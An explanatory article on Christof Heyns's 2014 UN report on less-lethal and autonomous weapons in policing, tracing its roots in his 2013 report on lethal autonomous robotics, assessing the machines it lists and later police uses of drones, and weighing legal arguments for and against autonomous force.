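# Christof Heyns's 2014 UN report on autonomous weapons in law enforcement

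## What is the report, and how did it grow out of the 2013 one?

*Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014) is a report to the United Nations General Assembly by Christof Heyns, an independent expert on the right to life. The 27-page document, numbered A/69/265 and dated 6 August 2014, covers four topics: regional human rights systems, less-lethal and unmanned weapons in law enforcement, countries that had resumed executions, and the use of statistics in protecting life. Section IV (paragraphs 65 to 89) covers the weapons in fewer than five pages.

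Law enforcement here means the use of state power, by police or others doing police work, to keep order and stop crime outside the conduct of hostilities. Less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas and rubber bullets, are meant to subdue people at a lower risk of death than firearms. An unmanned weapon has no person on board or beside it. A human may control it remotely, or it may be autonomous, meaning that once activated it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

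Heyns began section IV with the so-called less lethal weapons that police already carried, which sometimes kill. He then turned to what he called the depersonalization of force, the growing distance between the person using force and the person subjected to it. He did not propose a ban on autonomous weapons in police work, but left the question of whether they can be lawful there at all for "serious consideration" and asked UN bodies to take it up.

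Heyns (1959–2021) was a South African professor of human rights law at the University of Pretoria. From 2010 to 2016 he was the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. His report on police drones has "executions" in its title because he wrote it in that role.

A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid outsider whom the Human Rights Council, the UN's chief human rights body, appoints for at most six years to report on one subject or country. According to *Independent Human Rights Experts* (2025), a briefing by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, rapporteurs visit countries, write to governments about alleged violations, study themes and consult experts. They have no mandate to protect anyone, as the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes. Their reports are not binding, and governments can disregard them. Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, reported in June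 2010 on targeted killings by the United States, Israel and Russia. In another UN report that August, he wrote that the United States had given no answer on the substance and that Israel and Russia had ignored him.

A rapporteur can bring a subject to governments' attention. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter in a Pretoria collection of the rapporteurs' work, credits Alston and Heyns with doing that for both armed drones and autonomous weapons. The collection comes from Heyns's own university, so this is a friendly assessment, but the dates are at least consistent with it.

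### Force in war and force by police

Two bodies of law limit the force that states may use, and much of section IV depends on the difference between them. International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. It allows a soldier to attack an enemy fighter for being a fighter, whether or not he is dangerous at that moment. It protects civilians from direct attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting, but it permits attacks on lawful targets that may also harm civilians, provided the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. *From Protecting Lives to Protecting State* (Regan 2019) quotes a 2015 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that the rules on hostilities govern force against fighters and civilians who take part in the fighting, while the stricter rules of law enforcement govern force against people whom the law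 protects from direct attack.

International human rights law protects individuals against the state in both war and peace, and it is the main law on police use of force. The ICRC describes force under the law-enforcement rules as a last resort. Under these rules, whether someone can lawfully be targeted depends on the threat they pose, not on their status.

The detailed rules are in the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana. Officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible. If force is unavoidable, they must keep it in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and to their legitimate aim, and must minimize injury. Principle 9 allows officers to use firearms against people only to protect themselves or others when death or serious injury is imminent, to prevent a particularly serious crime that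 gravely threatens life, or to arrest or stop the escape of someone who presents such a danger. They may do so only if milder means are insufficient. The principle's last sentence permits the intentional lethal use of firearms only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

In April 2014, four months before the report on police weapons, Heyns (2014) named that last rule the "protect life" principle in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Under this principle, the state may intentionally take a life only to save another. In his example, police may not kill a fleeing thief who poses no immediate danger, even if the thief will otherwise escape. He pictured necessity as a ladder of force, which officers should climb no higher than they need to, and proportionality as a ceiling they may not pass, even where less force would not achieve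 their aim. The threat must also be immediate, by which he meant "a matter of seconds, not hours", and the state must show that a killing met all these conditions.

The General Assembly welcomed the Basic Principles without a vote in 1990, but they are not a treaty. Their authority has grown since. According to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, many of the key norms in them and in an earlier UN code of conduct for police are widely accepted as binding international law.

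### The 2013 report on lethal autonomous robotics

The rapporteurs worked on drones before they turned to autonomous weapons. In his August 2010 United Nations report, Alston widened the subject and called for urgent attention to robotic technologies, "especially but not limited to uses for warfare". He asked the Secretary-General to convene a group of officials, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to consider, among other things, whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. Heyns succeeded him that year and made the same request to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, as The Express Tribune reported.

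In April 2013, Heyns devoted a thematic report for the Human Rights Council to lethal autonomous robotics, or LARs. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) used the term for robotic weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Heyns noted that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which wanted such weapons banned, endorsed this definition. For him, the important element was the robot's autonomous "choice" about the target and the use of lethal force.

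He placed these weapons at one end of a continuum. At the other end, an armed drone has a human "in the loop", who decides whether to fire. In between are systems with a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can override it. Heyns doubted this safeguard because robots often process decisions in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind them. In such cases, he argued, the human is effectively out of the loop and the weapon is a LAR.

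Heyns also distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones, such as household appliances, which operate in structured and predictable environments. An autonomous system can function in an open and changing environment, so its actions may be unpredictable, especially when it encounters other autonomous systems. Calling a system autonomous does not mean it has anything like free will or moral agency.

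The line is hard to apply. Heyns wrote that no one had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but his list of weapons in use includes Israel's Harpy, which he described as an autonomous weapon that detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters. In 2010, Alston had listed the Harpy among weapons for which a human chooses the target. Heyns gave no reason for setting it aside, but perhaps he did so because it attacks equipment rather than people.

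Heyns worried first that a state would have less reason to hold back from using force if it risked none of its own soldiers, and that its public might stop paying attention. He also doubted that the machines could follow humanitarian law, which requires telling fighters from civilians and weighing civilian harm against military advantage. He thought a system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He granted that robots would not kill out of panic or revenge.

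Heyns also considered who would be responsible for a wrongful death, since a robot cannot be. He found difficulties with each of the most likely human candidates. A commander, for instance, is liable under existing rules if he knew or should have known that a subordinate planned a crime, but it is unclear whether he could understand a robot's programming well enough for that test to be fair. Suing the manufacturer would put the burden on victims, who would often be poor and in another country. Heyns mentioned possible solutions, such as assigning responsibility in advance or requiring the weapons to record what they do. He wrote that if no solution worked, the weapon should be considered unlawful.

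Heyns's remaining objection was that it may be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, a problem that better engineering would not solve. He called this "an overriding consideration", because if it is wrong, no level of performance can make up for it. At one point he came close to saying that it is wrong, writing that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over life and death. In his conclusions he was more guarded, accepting that LARs might comply with the law in some circumstances and putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy them.

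The recommendations were guarded. In paragraph 113 Heyns asked the Council to urge every state to declare a national moratorium on LARs until there was an international framework for them. At a minimum, states would stop making, testing and fielding the weapons, and would neither acquire them nor pass them on to others. The list does not include basic research. In paragraph 114 he asked for a high-level panel under the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, with experts from fields including robotics, military operations and philosophy. It would have a year to take stock of the technology, examine whether existing law was adequate and propose a framework. Heyns described the whole report as "a call for pause" and attributed the demand for a blanket ban to others.

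The 2013 report barely covers policing. Only four of the 83 paragraphs in its main part, 82 to 85, concern use outside armed conflict. Heyns observed there that drone use had spread easily beyond recognized battlefields, and that some governments treated the whole world as one battlefield in pursuit of suspected terrorists. He warned that a state could also use LARs at home against its opponents, demonstrators or the drug trade, and that robots would not question their orders. In a single sentence of legal argument, he wrote that domestic law enforcement carries a particular risk of arbitrary killing because LARs are bound to have difficulty meeting the stricter requirements of human rights law. He did not specify those requirements or explain why LARs would have difficulty meeting them.

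### How police came into the picture

Two more reports came between that sentence and section IV. The first, *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (the same title as the 2014 report), was published in September 2013 and dealt with armed drones. In it, Heyns took the view that drones are not illegal weapons. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* reprints a passage from the report in which he foresaw that some states might want armed drones for border patrols, operations against organized crime and crowd control at demonstrations.

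The second was the April 2014 report, in which Heyns compared the laws on police use of force in 146 countries. He had asked UN member states for their legislation, and 25 replied; for the rest he relied on public sources. Many of the laws were so loosely worded ("use all reasonable means necessary") that they left the decision to the individual officer. Some allowed lethal force in defence of property. Others allowed it if the suspected crime carried a certain sentence, often ten years or more in prison. Heyns called the sentence an unreliable guide to whether a suspect is dangerous. He looked only at statutes, not at court decisions, police orders or practice, so the survey may make some countries look better or worse than they are.

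A short passage near the end, in paragraphs 142 to 145, covers autonomous weapons. By then the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN disarmament treaty, had agreed to discuss them. Heyns welcomed this but urged the Human Rights Council to keep the subject on its own agenda, partly because states might use the weapons outside established armed conflicts. The passage does not draw on the document's earlier account of the law on police use of force, and a chapter on drones separates the two.

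In August Heyns brought the two together in Section IV, which assesses remote-controlled and autonomous weapons against the rules on police force. The section uses the term "autonomous weapons systems", which the April report had already used, with "lethal autonomous robots" (LARs) as an alternative. Heyns explained in footnote 47 that the CCW spoke of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and he himself had spoken of LARs, but on reflection he thought the word "lethal" "unduly restricts the discussion", since it leaves out less-lethal uses, for example in law enforcement.

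The correction is substantial, though it appears in a footnote. By the 2013 definition, a machine that decided by itself to fire rubber bullets into a crowd would not have been a LAR, because the force it chose was not meant to kill. In 2013 Heyns had counted less-lethal force among the possible benefits of robots, because it could reduce unnecessary deaths. But human rights law requires police to use the minimum force that the circumstances call for, whether or not anyone is likely to die, so the machine with the rubber bullets has to meet a legal test as well. Dropping "lethal" from the name brings bodily integrity and human dignity into the discussion alongside the right to life, and it also brings in the weapons that police are most likely to use on a crowd.

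## What does the report say about less-lethal weapons and police drones?

Section IV begins with the general premise that new devices let states moderate and monitor their use of force better than before. Heyns argued in paragraph 67 that these devices therefore "come with heightened responsibility". An officer with only a baton and a rifle has no option in between. If the state can issue an electric-shock weapon that records every discharge, it has one more way to avoid killing and less excuse for not knowing what its officers did. Heyns framed the duty as covering both the decision to use force and the accounting for it afterwards.

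He cited no authority for this, although part of it already had a legal basis. In his April 2014 United Nations report, he had pointed out that governments should equip officers with a range of weapons under the Basic Principles on police use of force. A state therefore cannot avoid the duty to use milder means by not buying any. If the premise is read literally, a rich police force must still meet a stricter standard than a poor one. Heyns did not discuss this. He was more concerned about who was choosing the weapons. He wrote that market forces often drive which weapons are available and how they are used, and that the buyers include private security companies as well as police.

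### When "less lethal" weapons kill

Heyns welcomed less-lethal weapons in general. They can save lives by giving an officer an alternative to a gun, and officers should use them when that is the case. But almost any force can kill in the wrong circumstances. He cited human rights groups' reports of deaths and injuries from rubber-coated metal bullets in the West Bank, tear gas in Bahrain, electric-shock weapons in the United States, rubber balls in Spain, and plastic bullets and water cannon in Turkey. Tear gas can build up in a confined space or set off a stampede. He gave no casualty totals, so the passage doesn't show how often these weapons kill.

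Heyns's April 2014 report described the UN Basic Principles' wording on less-lethal weapons as "almost like an unqualified endorsement". He attributed this to how little people knew about the risks when the UN drafted the principles.

The minimum-force rule covers less-lethal weapons too. In paragraph 72, Heyns feared that officers would rely on the label "less lethal" and not ask whether so much force was needed. Police who fire rubber bullets at a peaceful sit-in when they could have waited or talked can break the rule even if nobody dies. This matters because injuries are common. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which civilians were hurt in 40–50% of incidents where police used force.

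### The proposed standards

Heyns wanted states, international bodies and civil society to work out in detail how the Basic Principles apply to new weapons. Paragraph 75 lists, without giving numbers, what minimum standards might cover: how accurate a projectile must be, how much kinetic energy it may deliver to a body, how much electricity a device may use, and how much chemical irritant a spray may release. Standards would also limit where police use a weapon, for example by ruling out tear-gas grenades in closed spaces and Tasers near people standing on walls, who may fall.

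Limits on kinetic force are harder to set than the list suggests, because a limit meant to prevent one kind of injury may not prevent others. Fierz (2024), in *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, counted 36 known eye injuries from rubber pellets there since 1980. The authorities that first cleared projectiles of this type for crowd control allowed energies that they assumed were too low to penetrate the eye. But a blow can cause permanent loss of sight at energies lower than those needed to penetrate the eye.

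Heyns stressed training more than any other part of the scheme. Officers would learn the Basic Principles and then train separately on each device they carry, with a licence required for some. He treated this as part of precaution, the duty to organize police work so that the decision to shoot arises as rarely as possible. The April United Nations report illustrates the importance of precaution with *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), in which soldiers had killed suspected terrorists in the honest but mistaken belief that they were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights found that the poor control and organization of the operation violated the right to life, but that the soldiers' own use of force did not.

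Heyns also suggested that each state might need an independent panel, free of commercial and police interests, to select and test weapons. The panel would test each weapon together with its ammunition, sight and guidelines for use, under real conditions such as in the dark or in riot gear. He added that monitoring the use of force might have to become mandatory in many cases. In paragraph 68, he said only that states should consider whether the trade in these weapons needs controls beyond the Arms Trade Treaty, including export licences.

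### The machines on the list

The report discusses the depersonalization of force from paragraph 77 onward. Armed drones had already put distance between the two sides in war, and companies were now selling unmanned systems, often labelled "less lethal", to police and private security firms. Heyns expected buyers to use them against crowds, prison escapees and poachers, or to guard borders, pipelines and high-security prisons.

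Only some of Heyns's examples can release force without a human decision, and this difference matters for the rest of his argument.

| System | Weapon | What releases the force | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skunk (Desert Wolf, South Africa) | Pepper balls, paint or plastic balls | A human operator | Remote-controlled, armed |
| Shock drone (Chaotic Moon, US) | 80,000-volt dart | The drone, after its owner authorizes detention | Partly autonomous prototype, armed |
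| Shadowhawk (Vanguard, US) | Optional grenade launcher, shotgun or Taser | A human operator | Remote-controlled, can be armed |
| Riot-control ground robots | Tear gas, rubber bullets, paint and others | A human operator | Remote-controlled, armed |
| Tear-gas system (Germany) | Tear gas | A sensor, after a warning | Automatic, armed |
| Crowd-monitoring robots (Brazil, UAE) | None | Nothing | Autonomous according to Heyns, unarmed |

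Most of the weapons are remote-controlled, and the Skunk is typical. One person flies it and another controls its weapons, according to The Independent's *'Riot control drone' that shoots plastic bullets with 'real stopping power'*. *Tear Gassing by Remote Control* (Crowley 2015), a University of Bradford researcher's survey of machines that deliver tear gas and pepper spray, reports that the Skunk can fire 80 pepper balls a second and carries 4,000, enough for 50 seconds. Desert Wolf also advertised a control station from which a single operator could fly several Skunks in formation. Each would still be remote-controlled, but would get less human attention.

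The Skunk also shows why exports worried Heyns. In November 2015 the South African government told Crowley that Desert Wolf sold the aircraft without barrels or pepper balls, fitting only the brackets to hold them. The government said it could not control the sale because the aircraft fell below the thresholds in the international rules on missile technology. Regulators who assess each part separately can miss the weapon that the buyer assembles.

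Chaotic Moon's drone is harder to classify than Heyns's description of it suggests. He wrote that it could fire a dart at an intruder or a fleeing criminal. KSL's *Taser drone could stun criminals with 80K volts* quotes the company's account, in which the drone finds a person and sends video to the owner's phone, and the owner chooses whether to let the person through or detain them. If the owner chooses to detain them, the drone goes into "fully autonomous mode" until police arrive and stuns the person "if need be". The owner therefore chooses whom to detain, but the drone determines whether to shock them. That is close to the weapon Heyns was worried about, but he did not mention the feature. Marketplace's *Don't tase me, drone* (2014) quotes the company's statement that it had built the drone to raise awareness of technology outpacing regulation and had no plans to commercialize it. The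 public evidence that it worked was a demonstration at a festival in Texas, where it shocked a paid intern, according to CBS News' *SXSW 2014* (2014).

The tear-gas system is the hardest to classify. Once someone has switched it on, it detects an intruder, sounds a warning and, if the person goes further in, releases gas in measured doses without anyone's approval. Crowley classes such devices as "target activated", separate from those that need a human to authorize the gas. The definition of an autonomous weapon in paragraph 84, read literally, covers the system, but Heyns called it "automatic" and wrote in footnote 48 that autonomous weapons were not yet in use.

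Heyns's 2013 distinction gives some support for leaving this machine outside the definition, since a guarded room is structured and predictable, and a machine that gasses whoever crosses a line is hardly choosing among targets. But section IV does not repeat the distinction, so a reader cannot tell why the machine is excluded. The distinction also makes no difference to the person in the room, because a cleaner who does not understand the warning gets the same dose as a burglar. The maker's range included a model for rooms of up to 300 cubic metres. Heyns had said that tear-gas grenades should not be used in closed spaces of this kind, but he did not connect that point to the machine.

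The report also seems to name the wrong manufacturer for the system, VDI Technologiezentrum. Crowley traced the description to a 2007 German government survey of security research, which lists a company called SIDAG as the developer. VDI Technologiezentrum runs the civil-security research programme for Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research, so Heyns probably mistook the agency for the maker. Crowley found no details of any police purchase, and the German Foreign Office told him it knew of no business between SIDAG and German police.

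Other entries are also thinly sourced. For the Skunk and the shock drone, Heyns cited RT, the Russian state broadcaster. For the Shadowhawk, he cited prisonplanet.com, a website of the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. The claim about the Shadowhawk is sound, though, since Crowley found the same weapons on the maker's specification sheet. Crowley also cites press reports that a sheriff's office in Montgomery County, Texas, had bought a Shadowhawk in 2011 for surveillance, and that its chief deputy later spoke of adding rubber bullets and tear gas.

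Heyns wrote that the Skunk's purpose was to control crowds "without endangering the lives of the protesters or the security staff". Crowley quotes almost identical wording from the website of Desert Wolf, the manufacturer. Heyns thus repeated the company's safety claim without comment, although he had just warned against trusting the label "less lethal".

The report may describe fewer ground robots than it appears to. Heyns cites two web pages for them. One is about Chaotic Moon's drone, so the shock robot in paragraph 82 is probably that drone, which he had already described. The other is about RiotBot, a Spanish robot whose pepper-ball gun, according to Crowley, fires only by remote control. Heyns's footnote on the crowd-monitoring robots cites an article about Dubai but no source about Brazil. The article, El Sadafy's *Drones in Dubai to monitor crowds*, describes a small camera aircraft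 that watches football fans and sends live pictures to the police operations room. The aircraft carries no weapon, and little in the article suggests that it is autonomous.

This makes the list poor evidence that autonomous police weapons were close in 2014, but it does not undo the report's legal argument, which does not depend on any one product.

### What police have used since

As of December 2026, there is no confirmed case of police using an autonomous weapon against people, unless one counts devices that the target sets off. In the documented cases involving armed drones and robots, people decided whether to use force.

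The best-known case came in July 2016 in Dallas. Micah Johnson had shot and killed five police officers and was holding out in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, the police chief approved a plan to use a bomb-disposal robot. Officers steered it towards Johnson with about a pound of explosive on its arm and set off the charge, killing him. In 2018, a grand jury declined to indict any of them.

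It is arguable whether the killing of Johnson met the standards in Heyns's April United Nations report. The report counts bombs as intentional lethal force, which only the protection of life can justify. Johnson was armed and had said he would kill more officers. But Heyns also required the threat to be seconds away, and the police had time to plan, build and deliver a bomb. Distance also matters, because a robot at the door puts no officer in the line of fire while negotiations continue.

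Drones that carry tear gas have spread further. In April 2015 police in Lucknow, in northern India, said they had test-flown five drones, each able to carry two kilograms of pepper spray. By the end of that year Crowley had found no report that they had been used on a crowd. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza fence in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to farmers marching on Delhi in February 2024. Human operators controlled the drones in both places.

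The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for law enforcement, in types and quantities that suit the purpose. Police may therefore drop tear gas from a drone. In *Stop Turning a Blind Eye to Tear Gas Misuse*, Crowley (2018) complained that no party had publicly raised police misuse of these chemicals with the organization that oversees the treaty, and that the organization had never addressed what "law enforcement" covers.

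The Israeli army has come closer to using autonomous weapons in the West Bank, where its soldiers also do police work. In 2022 it installed turrets above the al-Aroub refugee camp that fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps track the target, but a soldier decides whether to fire.

Haiti is by far the deadliest case. Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026) describes how its security forces have attacked gangs since March 2025 with quadcopters fitted with explosives, often in densely populated parts of the capital. Human Rights Watch recorded 141 strikes and at least 1,243 deaths up to 21 January 2026, including those of 43 adult civilians and 17 children, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. A drone also exploded by accident at a police base in August 2025, killing two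 officers.

Haiti's government runs the drone strikes through a task force created in 2025. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the force includes police units but operates without National Police oversight. It also includes private contractors, among them former US Navy SEAL Erik Prince's company, Vectus Global, which sent nearly 200 people to Haiti, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. Strikes rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January, and the deadliest killed 57 people. Human Rights Watch concluded that many of the attacks "appear to be attempts to target and kill people", which implies that people chose the targets. None of these accounts describes the drones as autonomous.

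Human Rights Watch judged that many of the strikes amounted to unlawful, extrajudicial killings. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called the use of lethal force against the gangs unnecessary, disproportionate and likely a violation of international law, according to the Taipei Times. Necessity and proportionality are the tests for police use of force, and under them the figure of 60 civilians is misleadingly small. Gang membership alone does not make someone a lawful target for police, so the state would have to justify each of the 1,243 deaths by the threat that person posed at that moment.

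## Why might autonomous weapons be harder to justify in policing than in war?

Heyns argued the point in paragraphs 83 to 86. He first asked whether remote-controlled weapons should be "as readily viewed as legal weapons" in policing as in armed conflict. He doubted this because an army fights people the state regards as enemies, while police use force on people the state has a duty to protect, including suspects.

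Heyns argued that police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider each case before using force, including what the person intends. A soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy, but a police officer has to work out whether a man reaching into his jacket wants a gun or his papers. Heyns added that unmanned systems generally cannot capture anyone. A drone, for example, can only hit a suspect or leave him alone.

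Heyns questioned how far autonomous weapons could determine the permissible level of force, given their limited ability to interpret human intentions and "the subtleties of human behaviour". He also thought many people would see force from an unmanned system as an affront to human dignity. He wrote that using such systems on striking mine workers "could easily be viewed as less than human treatment", even if the weapons were less lethal.

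The duty to consider each case counts mainly against autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot can judge intentions through a camera, if imperfectly. The points about capture and dignity also apply to remote-controlled weapons. The dignity point is also underdeveloped, because Heyns described how people would see the treatment but did not explain why it would be wrong. His example may come from South Africa, where police shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana in 2012. But those officers were there in person, and the strikers might well have preferred a drone with pepper balls to police with rifles.

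Heyns ends the argument in paragraph 86 by asking whether unmanned systems, and autonomous weapons in particular, can be lawful "per se" in law enforcement. A weapon that is unlawful per se is unlawful however carefully someone uses it. Rifles are not unlawful per se, even though police can misuse them. Heyns did not use the phrase "meaningful human control" in this section. The phrase, which became central to his later answer, means that a human must have real, informed control over each use of force.

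### An escaping prisoner and an enemy soldier

Heyns expected unmanned weapons to be used on prison fences, among other places. Suppose a prison mounts a gun on its outer fence, with cameras and software that select a target and fire without human approval. A prisoner serving four years for burglary gets through the inner fence and runs for the outer one.

A sentry gun can reliably detect that someone has crossed a line, but it must not fire at a burglar who, like the fleeing thief in Heyns's April 2014 report, poses no immediate danger. This holds even if the burglar has been convicted of a violent crime, according to *Defending the Boundary*, a 2017 Geneva Academy briefing on sentry weapons.

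Now suppose the prisoner is carrying a metal bar and there is a guard near the gate. A loudspeaker can order him to stop, perhaps in his own language, but his failure to obey proves little, since he may be deaf or panicking. The Geneva Academy points to European Court of Human Rights cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, in which the authorities still had to decide whether lethal force was absolutely necessary, even if someone ignored a warning or appeared to carry a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, adds that people may not know how to behave in front of a machine and may look threatening without meaning to. For example, the prisoner may swing the bar towards the guard as he turns to see who is shouting at him.

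An autonomous gun might have an electric-shock dart to use first. It would then have to detect whether its target had climbed three metres up a fence, where a shock could cause a fatal fall. It would also have to determine whether even the dart was more force than the situation required.

An autonomous gun cannot detain a person, but it can alert the guards, light the yard and send the person's position to a patrol. Better sensors would raise the alarm earlier and make an arrest more likely, which would weaken the case for letting the gun fire.

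If all this fails and the prisoner threatens nobody, the prison has to let him go and search for him later. If he is about to hit the guard on the head with the bar, lethal force may be lawful, but only to defend the guard. Crossing the fence, which the machine detects best, does not justify shooting him in either case.

If the same gun stood outside a military base during active fighting and an enemy soldier in uniform crossed the line, his status would generally make him a lawful target. Most of the questions that arose with the prisoner would not apply. The gun would still have to recognize whether the soldier was wounded or surrendering, which Heyns thought in 2013 would be difficult for robots, and account for any civilians nearby. These tasks are hard, but when a soldier is in uniform and no one else is around, much of what the gun must determine is already clear. A Samsung engineer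 said of the Korean demilitarized zone, where the company's sentry robots stood, "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." But the Geneva Academy notes that North Korean defectors have crossed there, as a South Korean civilian once did.

Which rules apply depends on what the gun is used for, even in wartime. If an army used it to guard a prisoner-of-war camp, the stricter rules would still apply to an escape. Under the Third Geneva Convention, using weapons against escaping prisoners is an extreme measure, and warnings must always come first. A leading 1960 commentary on the convention adds that even when a prisoner crosses a "death line", "[f]ire may not be opened automatically". "Automatically" here presumably means "as a matter of course" rather than "by machine", but that still rules out a gun that fires at anyone who crosses the line.

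Courts have already ruled on cruder devices. East Germany's border fence had mines that fired fragments when someone touched a trip-wire. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights held that the use of mines and automatic-fire systems, together with orders to "annihilate border violators", flagrantly infringed human rights. The former head of the border troops argued in a related case that high fences and warning signs kept people from wandering in. The precedent has limits, because the court condemned a whole system for stopping people from leaving the country, and a trip-wire cannot distinguish between people.

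A Turkish case from 2006 is closer to the prison example. Security forces had mined the ground around their station, and a boy named Erkan Erol lost a leg when he followed his sheep into the minefield. The court did not reject the use of mines to protect the station, but it found that a fence and signs were not enough to protect the boy's life. The Geneva Academy infers that human rights law does not completely rule out automated killing zones, but that the state must keep out anyone protected by the law whom the weapon might hit. A prison can hardly do this, since nearly everyone inside the fence is such a person.

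### Heyns's answer in 2016

Two years after the report, Heyns (2016) concluded in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems (AWS)* that fully autonomous weapons "should have no role to play in law enforcement". He based this on the police's duty to protect the public, the personal judgement that human rights law requires, and the rights to bodily integrity and dignity.

Heyns used "fully autonomous" to mean without meaningful human control. He accepted that machine autonomy can enhance human autonomy when humans keep such control, but he would then hold them to higher standards. His example, quoted by the Geneva Academy, is a hostage-taker who is exposed too briefly for a human sniper to react, but long enough for a system with facial recognition to shoot him. Humans would already have identified the man and decided that only killing him could save the hostage, so the machine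 would determine only when to fire. The Geneva Academy does not rule out such a system if humans supervise it constantly and confine it to a small area and a short period.

Much depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. If the term covers only weapons outside meaningful human control, they are fairly easy to reject, but it is harder to decide which weapons those are. Suppose a guard switches on a prison's automated gun each evening, watches its camera feed and can press a stop button. Heyns had warned in 2013 that being able to override a machine may be worthless if it acts too fast, so he would probably have called this gun fully autonomous. If the guard had to approve every shot, the gun would not be an autonomous weapon. It would be harder to classify if he had ten seconds to object before it fired.

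In the 2016 article, Heyns also objected to the timing of the decision. Algorithms determine "in advance, on the basis of hypotheticals", when to release force, before any emergency compels anyone to decide. He developed this objection in an article on war, *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), where he compared autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, by which a legislature condemns people it knows nothing about.

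The comparison fits policing better than war, because police must leave the decision to kill until the last possible moment. A governor who approves the gun's settings in March has in effect already decided whether to shoot a man who runs in October. Officers also follow rules written in advance, but they can depart from them when the rule-maker did not foresee the situation. A machine that could depart from its rules in the same way would weaken this objection, but nobody would know in advance exactly what it would do.

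### The case for police robots

Heyns's 2013 report contains some of the best arguments for autonomous weapons. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot to save himself. A robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires. In a phrase Heyns borrowed, it "can shoot second". Robots might also immobilize a person instead of killing him, and they can leave a digital record for investigators. Heyns cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", a component that would make a military robot follow the laws of war.

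The argument about fear may be even stronger for police. An officer who mistakes a phone for a gun may kill the person holding it in what he believes is self-defence. A robot has no life to defend, so it can wait to see what the object is. Heyns also reported the view that if robots complied with the law better than humans, states might be obliged to use them. His own 2014 premise, that better technology brings greater responsibility, supports this view, since a police force that had a safer machine would have to justify not using it.

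Reason's *Killer Robots* reports the view of Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, that robots might protect human rights in combat better than soldiers do now. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* argues that in ordinary policing, fewer face-to-face encounters would give officers fewer chances to abuse people, and robotics could make policing more objective. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, looked to rules for American police. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) also favours regulation, and adds that robots equipped for force will require a systematic rethinking of the rules on force.

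Most of these benefits come from sending a machine in place of an officer, not from letting it decide when to fire. A remote-controlled robot can also wait for a suspect to shoot first, and it can record everything. The Geneva Academy also observes that a machine which removes the danger to officers removes a key justification for deadly force. The remaining justification is the defence of other people, but a hostage may already be dead if the machine waits for the suspect to shoot first.

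Autonomy itself lets a weapon react faster and work without a radio link, both of which Heyns listed in 2013 as reasons armies want it. These advantages matter less to police, who can often wait, surround a building or keep talking. A hostage-taker exposed for a split second is an exception, but in that case humans have already decided to kill.

### Reading intentions

Heyns's doubts about what machines can understand concerned the technology of 2014. Human Rights Watch shared them that year, arguing that a robot might misread tone of voice, facial expression and body language. It saw "little prospect" of a weapon intelligent enough to talk someone down from a standoff.

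The second of these claims is less convincing now. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and the leading systems can hold long conversations and respond to what a person tells them. Human Rights Watch's other reason for doubt was that someone in a standoff may be more willing to listen to a fellow human, and an AI system's fluency does not remove that concern.

AI systems have also become much better at describing pictures and video, which helps them tell a phone from a gun. Intention is harder to identify, because a camera records only behaviour. To train or test a machine on police encounters, someone has to label what each person meant to do. For people whom police have shot, the label may rest on the officer's account of what he feared. A machine that learned from such labels could repeat the officers' mistakes while appearing objective.

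The task is even harder when threats are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people approach the prison fence over several years and one of them is about to kill someone. A machine that judges 99% of both attackers and harmless people correctly will probably identify the attacker, but it will also mistake about ten harmless people for attackers. If it shoots everyone it identifies as an attacker, about ten of the eleven people it shoots will be harmless. A human guard with the same error rate would do no better. Either would make fewer mistakes if they could look again or call for help, which is a reason to use the machine as an alarm.

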